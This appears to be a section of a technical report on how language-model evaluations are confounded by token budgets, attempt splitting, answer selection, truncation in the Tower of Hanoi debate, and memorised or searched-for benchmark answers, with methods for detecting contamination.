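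### One long attempt or ten short ones

The same total budget can be used for one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth each, and counted the ten as a success if any succeeded.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts, same total | Total budget at which ten pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
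| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M–30M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M–10M |

Short attempts work well on questions that a model can answer in one go, but on tasks that take many steps, splitting the token budget too early leaves every attempt unfinished. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split across ten attempts than when it all went to one, so the length of each attempt still affected their scores even at a million tokens per attempt.

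Someone still has to pick the right answer out of the ten, and Yang and colleagues show that a poor selection method can lower the score. Five models each wrote solutions to 100 programming problems, and a single answer per problem gave 419 correct out of 500. When each model wrote three answers per problem and chose between them, the total fell to 376. The choosing step often returned nothing usable, and keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Running the same three programs on the examples in the problem statement, and keeping whichever passed the most, gave 453. The totals of 376, 437 and 453 came from the same candidate programs, so they differ only because of the selection rule.

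### When a model runs out of room

A token limit can also cut a model off before it finishes, or make the task impossible from the start. Such limits were one of the main issues in a 2025 dispute over an Apple paper.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. The models had to list every move. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both limited to 64,000 tokens.

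The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how far reasoning in these models can scale.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A model that knows the method still has to write out thousands of moves, and may stop because the list is too long. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying the reply was meant as satire. Its central point is still easy to check with arithmetic.

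Lawsen used ten tokens per move, a figure checked with OpenAI's tokenizer. The prompt asked for complete lists of moves in the reasoning as well as the answer, so the table shows the tokens needed to write the solution once (in the answer only) and twice (in both).

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, written once | Tokens, written twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
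| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

A model can write out the 12-disc Tower of Hanoi solution once within 64,000 tokens, but not twice, and the 13-disc solution doesn't fit at all. These counts are based on OpenAI's tokenizer, which Claude and DeepSeek-R1 don't use, so their counts may differ. At 16 tokens per move, a single copy of the 12-disc solution would exceed the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 discs.

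However, the limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, since that solution takes less than a tenth of the available tokens even if the model writes it twice. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that models repeat the growing list at every step, which would have used up 64,000 tokens at six or seven discs and explained the collapse. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen conceded in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argued that the models stopped early because they misjudged how many tokens they had left.

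Shojaee and colleagues answer that in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 100 of 1,023. If the model had only cut its answer short to save space, the moves it did list would have been correct.

Lawsen was clearly right about a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution, but the original test marked models wrong for failing to find one. The revised paper keeps only the smaller puzzles and notes that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

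### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight discs, which suggests that giving up is not the whole explanation. The same model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, so a long solution alone does not make a puzzle hard.

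Giving up accounted for most failures in some models. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models puzzles with up to 12 discs and used a panel of other models to identify failures in which the model abandoned the task as too long. These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of Apple's test, but only 10.7% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They state that all the puzzles were well within current models' token limits, so they think the models that gave up misjudged how much room was left.

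These figures are hard to reconcile with the early wrong moves in Apple's data. One possible reason is that Shojaee and colleagues kept only responses in the requested format, which may have removed many responses where the model stopped without producing a list.

Occasional mistakes could explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five discs in 73% of attempts, seven in 28%, eight in 8% and ten almost never. On average, it would make its first mistake at about move 100. The models Apple tested did better than this on five discs, but the overall shape is similar, and a model's reasoning doesn't have to change at eight discs to produce it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that results on a version of the puzzle with shuffled labels fit a build-up of small random errors.

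This would also explain why giving the models the solution method didn't help in Apple's tests, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a model can make mistakes without that randomness. Stronger evidence against the slip explanation is that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs, though it got past move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate would not normally produce.

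Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the tests to nine puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Performance again fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching instead of real step-by-step reasoning. That inference is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because the chance of success under their own formula, accuracy per move raised to the number of moves, also falls abruptly.

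Changing the harness changes the result far more than the findings above suggest. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the Tower of Hanoi into very small steps and solved it for 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a firm result. On a different task, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports 1% accuracy on long problems without tools and 88% when the model could write and run code.

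Shojaee and colleagues reply that a program would reveal little about reasoning, since standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, but it doesn't show that the models have a fundamental limit. The results support the narrower conclusion that these models were unreliable at writing out long solutions unaided in a single response.

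An evaluator can often distinguish truncation from a reasoning failure by raising the token limit and rerunning the failures. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 16 model configurations ran out of tokens at a limit of 8,192 on a counting task of increasing length. With a limit of 32,768, six gave wrong answers, which are real errors. Eight ran out again, so the longest count they can handle remains unknown, and the other two reached the end of the test.

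### Reasoning better or stopping sooner

A shorter chain of thought can look more efficient either because the model reaches the right answer in fewer tokens or only because it stops sooner. Carlon and colleagues designed their August 2026 study to distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers ran OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they cut the high-effort run at the length where the lower-effort run had finished, then forced an answer from both. The lower setting scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

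It would be easy to conclude that low effort produces better reasoning per token. But the comparison always takes place at the moment when the lower-effort run has just finished, while the high-effort run is usually still in the middle of its work. The researchers therefore also stopped every run at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs had finished:

- Lower effort was ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points overall.
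- Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points in its favour.
- Pairs in which both runs were still going contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the differences within this group was statistically clear.

Most of low effort's advantage at 512 tokens therefore came from finishing sooner. High effort could be more accurate when it had enough tokens to finish, so evaluators using the same model and questions might rank low effort first under a tight cap and last under a loose one.

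An instruction can make a model finish sooner and may also change how it reasons. When the researchers told Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritise an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Many more runs had finished by then, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, which suggests that the reasoning itself had changed. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to be sure of.

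Stating a token limit in the prompt was much less effective. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, median reasoning length on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. A limit stated in the prompt doesn't reliably control reasoning length, so an evaluator who needs a real limit has to enforce it in the harness.

### When more reasoning lowers the score

Extra reasoning gives a model a chance to correct a mistake and also a chance to spoil a correct answer. Yang and colleagues express the balance for a model that reviews its first answer and may revise it:

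change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*

Here *p* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. If *r* is 20% and *d* is 5%, a model that starts at 60% gains five points, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 80%, above which revision lowers the score.

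In their tests, revision changed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 76.7% to 80.0% in mathematics and from 99% to 98% in programming. Each change amounts to only one or two problems. The effect was much larger on tasks that involved operating apps, where the model reviewed its progress after every two steps: its success rate fell from 48.7% to 34.4%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.020 to $0.030. Actions in those tasks are hard to undo, so bad advice partway through can do lasting damage.

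Long reasoning can also be wasteful or harmful on easy problems. In the Apple tests, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

### Token efficiency and matched budgets

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on simple algorithmic problems, such as deciding which of two symbols is in the majority. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at low, medium and high effort, but with reasoning turned off it soon fell to chance as the problems grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens than GPT-5.2 and was less accurate on the majority problem, so using more tokens does not guarantee higher accuracy.

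Differences in token use start to affect accuracy once tokens are capped. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports results for six models on four mathematics benchmarks, with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Without a tight limit, the models' average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Models that normally used fewer tokens tended to lose less accuracy under tight limits, and a model's normal token use predicted its loss better than its normal accuracy did.

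A matched budget gives models the same token limit but can restrict one more than another. A limit of 8,000 tokens is ample for a model that usually needs 5,000, but it cuts off much of the work of one that usually needs 18,000. This is the right way to test which model does best within 8,000 tokens, but testing which can solve harder problems requires a limit high enough for both to finish. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide shared range, which answers both questions and shows whether the ranking changes with the budget.

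Evaluators should publish both the token limit and the number of tokens used, and state whether each count includes input, visible output, hidden reasoning and failed attempts. Many published results don't give a token limit. If the provider's record omits hidden tokens, an evaluator can give two models the same limit without knowing how much reasoning either model did.

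## How can remembered answers be told from reasoned ones?

Comparing models at the same token budget is still unfair if one of them has already seen the answers. A model that remembers an answer may need very few reasoning tokens to produce it, so it can look accurate and efficient. Several tests can reveal recall, but each detects only some of the ways a model can be exposed to an answer.

### Four ways to know the answer already

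The problem about Janet's ducks, whose answer is $18, can illustrate them:

- In verbatim recall, the model saw this exact problem in training and reproduces the answer or the whole worked solution.
- With a near-duplicate, it saw the same problem in other words, perhaps about a farmer whose hens lay 16 eggs.
- With a learned template, it saw thousands of problems in which someone uses part of a stock and sells the rest, and it fits the new numbers into familiar steps.
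- With search, it may never have seen the problem in training, but it can use the web during the test and finds a page with the solution.

Changing the number of eggs in the question would expose a model that remembers the answer 18, but not one that applies a remembered template, so templates are the hardest of the four to tell from reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by something like "muscle memory".

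Evaluators have five main ways to look for answers remembered from training:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for matching text | The training data | Reworded copies |
| Ask the model to complete a truncated question | Access to the model | Reworded copies |
| Change the numbers or the wording | Altered questions that are correct and equally hard | Templates, and recall in a model that can also solve the altered questions |
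| Write equivalent new questions | Skilled writers and evidence of equal difficulty | The same |
| Use questions dated after training | A reliable date for the end of training | New questions that closely resemble old ones |

### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by flagging training documents that share a long run of words or characters with a test question. OpenAI used a run of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely repeat the search, because few developers publish their training data.

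Olmo 3 is an exception. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of the model's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, took the closest matches to each test question, and had another model judge whether learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the question. They found sufficient matches for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test. None of the usual filters removed more than 6.5% of these matches on its own.

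The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds, because any large collection of Python code will contain functions that do some of the same tasks, such as flattening a nested list. ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, is a clearer case. The search found at least 49.5% of its test questions word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger's team then measured how near-duplicates affect scores. They trained models on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of stories that require several steps of deduction, and tested them on both halves. Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each. The team estimated that duplicates naturally occur at a rate of four per 10,000 training items. When they mixed in duplicates at that rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. A search for copies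 of particular questions would miss this gain, because the model improved on questions it had seen no copies of.

Different methods can also give very different figures for the same benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied three of them to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A text search flagged 13.8% of 513 questions. Rewording 100 questions to refer to things indirectly lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 points across six models. A third test, in which the models guessed missing parts of the questions, flagged 72.5%. The first figure counts copies, the second measures dependence on wording, and the third measures familiarity, so none of them measures the share of correct answers that came from memory.

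### Asking a model to finish the question

An evaluator without access to the training data can give the model the start of a question and check whether it supplies the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. One problem in MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems, is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, produced a different question.

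The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with Llama's 2.4%. Mathematical skill is a poor explanation, since the missing text often contains information needed for the calculation. Qwen also fails to complete truncated questions from the newest benchmarks, which rules out a general ability to guess how competition questions end.

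The discovery undermined reports from several groups that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had made the model better at retrieving memorized MATH-500 answers.

A model that fails the completion test may still be contaminated. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each GSM8K question from its training data, with 16 tries at each. It reached the right answer at least once for 39.8% of the original questions but only 17.6% of reworded ones. Training on reworded test questions would therefore probably be much harder to detect with this test than training on the originals.

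*Excess Separability* (2026) explains another test, which checks for memory of the whole benchmark file. There is no reason for a model to assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to shuffled orders unless it has seen the published order. If the published order does get a higher probability, the evaluator can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it misses questions that entered the training data one at a time.

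### Changing the numbers or the wording

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for some small models, such as Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names.

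They also highlighted how much scores varied between the 50 sets, with Gemma 2 9B's best and worst more than 12 points apart. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model with a constant 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 questions by luck alone.

The drop from the original questions is better evidence, but it could also occur because the altered questions were harder. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if the new numbers were slightly harder to work with, most models would do worse even if none had seen the originals. An altered question can also be faulty, for example if it makes someone sell half an egg. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers in similar ranges, reviewed ten versions of each template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. These checks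 should catch most faulty questions but may miss a small increase in difficulty.

Results from studies that contaminate models on purpose differ on how much of the benefit of having seen a question remains after it is reworded. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. But when the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers in the questions, accuracy fell back to the uncontaminated level, which was almost zero for models this small.

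In another experiment, having seen the answers still helped models when the tasks were reworded. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 programming tasks with four options each. Nothing in a task revealed the correct option, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on the same tasks. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording and 2.8 to 5.6 points after deeper changes to the task's structure.

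The difference probably comes from what the models had to remember. Schaeffer's models had to reproduce a whole solution, and one wrong token could ruin the rest. Adding ordinary randomness to the choice of tokens was enough to cut some scores by a factor of 40. Singh's much larger models had to remember only a link between a task's label and one option, and the rewording preserved that link. Rewording may therefore expose a model that has memorised a whole solution but miss one that has memorised only the answer.

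### Why reasoning can hide recall

A model that can solve both the original and the altered question will get both right, even if it remembers only the original. To keep reasoning from masking memory, Lan and colleagues also made models answer immediately. They compared questions known to be in Qwen2.5-Math's training data with versions whose numbers and story they had changed. In one example, a 12-inch stack of six books became a 15-inch stack of five notebooks. Their control was GSM1k, a question set published after the model's training data ended.

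| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy, same numbers | Accuracy, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set, reworded | Allowed | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| GSM8K training set, reworded | None | 42.3% | 33.2% |
| MATH training set | None | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM1k | None | 23.3% | 22.2% |

The model showed no sign of memorisation when it was allowed to reason. Without reasoning, it scored 9 points higher on the GSM8K questions with familiar numbers and 18 points higher on the MATH questions, but only about one point higher on GSM1k. Comparing immediate answers to old and altered questions helps to distinguish recall from internal computation, which makes the no-chain-of-thought test more informative.

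A difference in difficulty could hardly explain the 18-point gap. People checked 100 of the new questions from each benchmark and found 99 correct in each set. They judged 93 of the GSM8K questions to be as hard as the originals, five harder and two easier, and the MATH figures were almost identical.

Lan and colleagues also tested commercial models on public test questions. GPT-4o scored 38.0% on MATH-500 and 32.9% on the altered versions, while GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. They express the result as a "contamination confidence", *C*, calculated from the *p*-value of the difference:

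*B* = 1 ÷ (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*), and *C* = *B* ÷ (*B* + 1)

This formula applies when *p* is below about 0.37, and above that *C* is 0.5. A *p*-value of 0.01 gives a *C* of 0.89. But *C* is an upper bound on the probability of contamination, and it assumes a 50% chance of contamination before the test. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a tiny gap on a very large benchmark could give a value close to 1.

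The method works only if an evaluator can reliably make the model answer without reasoning first. This excludes several of the strongest models of late 2026, whose reasoning can't be turned off.

### Writing new questions

The most convincing comparison uses questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models.

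A fresh set is useful only if it is as hard as the old one, so they matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also ran three checks:

1. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
2. People with 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.
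3. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most versions of Mistral's and Microsoft's Phi models did worse on it. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop.

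A small drop doesn't show that the training data was clean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have filtered their data better, or that their models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for only that model.

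Newly written test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Zhang's team committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so an evaluator can't assume that later models haven't seen it. Testing a commercial model also sends the questions to its provider. The team expected providers not to train on them, but held some problems back in case of a leak.

An alternative that takes less work is to test a model on questions published after its training ended. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), GPT-4's performance fell sharply on medium and hard competition problems released after its training data ended, which suggested that memorisation had helped it on older ones. But newer contests may be harder, so an evaluator should also check how human contestants did. Publication dates can also be misleading, because a developer may continue training on newer material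 after the stated cut-off, and a new problem may be a light revision of an old one.

### When success doesn't fall with difficulty

Recall can also show up in which problems a model gets right within a single benchmark. Greenblatt noticed this when choosing problems for the filler-token experiments. On old problems from AIME, the AMC contests and the MATH benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right with no written reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to how hard the problems were.

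For a model that works out its answers, harder problems should be harder. They usually need more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Remembering the number 7 takes no more effort if the problem behind it is difficult. Suppose a model remembers a share *c* of the answers at every level of difficulty and solves a share *s* of the rest:

success rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

| Difficulty | Nothing remembered | 70% remembered |
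|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 97% |
| Medium | 50% | 85% |
| Hard | 20% | 76% |

Recall raises the whole curve and flattens it, shrinking the gap between easy and hard problems from 70 points to 21. The curve would be completely flat only if almost all the correct answers came from memory, or if recall were more common on hard problems, perhaps because famous hard problems have more copies online.

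A curve can be flat for other reasons:

- The benchmark may be so easy for the model that even its hardest problems are within reach.
- The difficulty ratings may be poor. If they were random, success wouldn't depend on them.
- Hidden reasoning may have leaked into a test that was supposed to measure immediate answers, since a model that reasons at length can solve nearly everything.

None of these fits Greenblatt's result well. Opus 4.5 produced the difficulty ratings itself, which is a weakness, but its success fell smoothly as rated difficulty rose on the 907 less familiar problems that Greenblatt used instead, so the ratings had some validity. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 correctly answered only about half of those rated at three to four minutes, so it is unlikely to have found every AIME problem easy. Leaked reasoning is also unlikely, because Greenblatt started each reply with "Answer:".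 Recall is by far the best explanation, although the curve can't show which answers the model remembered.

A sloping curve doesn't rule out recall, as the second column of the table shows. The best way to guard against recall is to use questions that nobody is likely to have written down. Greenblatt designed the chained questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* this way, combining unrelated facts and avoiding phrases that come with a ready-made answer. For example, "the 17th US president" appears so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a question about that president's birthday is effectively a one-step question. Because of this design, Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on the two-step questions is good evidence that a model can give an immediate correct answer without having memorized it.

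### Estimating how much a model remembered

A fresh test set also makes it possible to estimate how many answers a model recalled. Suppose a model scores 85% on a public benchmark and 70% on a fresh, equally difficult set. If it recalled a share *q* of the public answers and solved the rest at its usual rate, then:

0.85 = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.70

*q* = (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.50

By this estimate, the model recalled half of the public answers. Out of 100 questions, it would recall 50 and solve 35 of the other 50, for a total of 85. Without recall, it would still have solved about 35 of the 50 it remembered, so recall added only 15 points to the score.

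The estimate assumes that the two sets are equally hard, that the fresh set is unseen, that remembered answers are always right, and that the remembered questions are no easier than the rest. It also assumes that training on some questions didn't help with others, which the MuSR experiment contradicts. Token budgets and scoring rules must be the same for both sets.

A difference in difficulty between the fresh and public sets can easily make the estimate useless. The table shows how the estimate changes if the fresh set is easier or harder.

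| Difficulty of the fresh set | Score the model would get on the public set without recall | Estimated share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points easier | 65% | 57% |
| Equal | 70% | 50% |
| 5 points harder | 75% | 40% |
| 10 points harder | 80% | 25% |
| 15 points harder | 85% | 0% |

Small samples make the estimate more uncertain. With 200 questions in each set, chance alone gives it a 95% range of about 26% to 66%. The estimate is almost useless when scores are near 100%. For example, scores of 96% and 95% imply that the model recalled 20% of the answers, but the one-point difference could easily be noise.

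If a model remembers mostly questions that it could have solved anyway, the estimate will be too low. For example, Lan's immediate-answer scores for Qwen2.5-Math, 49.3% and 31.3%, give an estimate of only 26%, even though every question from the MATH training set was in the model's training data. When the model is allowed to reason, its GSM8K scores show no sign of recall.

A model can see an answer in training without learning it. Singh's training data included each answer 64 times, but the models still chose the wrong option in most of the tasks they had seen. The effect of exposure on scores depends on how strongly Singh applied the training, so evaluators can't subtract it from other scores as a correction. Singh concludes more generally that detecting exposure to a benchmark is different from measuring how much that exposure changed the score.

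### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

Partly because of contamination, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a problem in an open-source program and pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced the decision and advised other developers to do the same. It explained that the leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and that many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

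Faulty tests made contamination easier to notice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the task descriptions. One test required the `edit_only` setting in Django, a tool for building websites. The task description didn't ask for this setting, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added it around version 4.1.

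This shows that GPT-5.2 had useful outside knowledge, but not necessarily that it had memorised the benchmark. An experienced Django programmer might also remember `edit_only` from the release notes. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix in front of it and could change its approach as it went. A judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the published examples:

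- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task after a short hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file and function.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the fix from the task's identification number alone.

These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the material. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The 31 nearly impossible tasks suggest that the effect could be large, since they are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, so this is only a rough guide.

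OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up answers it never saw in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical benchmarks and agents that search the web over many steps. They distinguished three kinds of leak: the search results may include a URL that points to the benchmark, a page may contain the question without its answer, or a page may contain both.

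Researchers checked web addresses against known patterns, measured how much text each page shared with the question, and used a model to judge whether the page revealed the answer. On one benchmark, this method detected 83.3% of the exposed answers that people had found, with no false positives.

Finding a benchmark question during a search consistently helped only when the answer appeared with it. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. Its prediction was right 19% of the time in the step where it found an answer and 79% of the time in the next step. Finding the question without the answer helped much less, so a benchmark's name in the search log isn't enough to dismiss a result.

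Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The figure presumably comes from comparing the agent's score on the whole set, 24.8%, with its score on questions whose search results contained no suspicious address, 20.8%. That seems high for answers copied from the web, since pages revealed the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

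A high leakage rate can have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search could have added only two points. The 97% may include answers remembered from training, since MedQA has been public for years.

Turning search off is the simplest remedy, but it also removes legitimate research from the test. Wang's team suggests giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, but the collection has to suit the benchmark. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no exposed MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

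### Does a remembered method count as reasoning?

A model that has learned how to solve a type of problem can pass most of these tests. Lan's team considers that the right result. They argue that if training on many altered problems enables a model to solve a hidden one with new numbers, the model has learned the underlying problem and its score reflects real ability. Mirzadeh's team has a stricter standard. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which excludes imitating steps seen in training.

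The stricter definition would rule out much of what people do in a mathematics exam, where students are supposed to recognise a type of problem and apply a method they have practised. Choosing the right method and carrying it out correctly are part of solving a problem. But a practised method can fail when a problem differs from the usual pattern, and a high benchmark score doesn't show how different the problem has to be before that happens.

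One test is to add irrelevant information to a problem. If the problem mentioned that five of Janet's eggs were smaller than average, a model following a template might subtract five, although the answer would still be $18. When Mirzadeh's team added such details to GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They took this as evidence of pattern matching, but it may be fairer to conclude that the models had learned that every number in a school problem matters, which is usually true. The models were also from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

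Another way is to test the same skill on a different benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on near-duplicates improved results on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but mostly not on related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalization. The evidence is limited because some of the comparison benchmarks were a poor match. For MuSR, the comparison was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement.

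A model that shows clear signs of memorisation may still be able to reason. Microsoft's Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

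## When does a change in scoring look like a change in ability?

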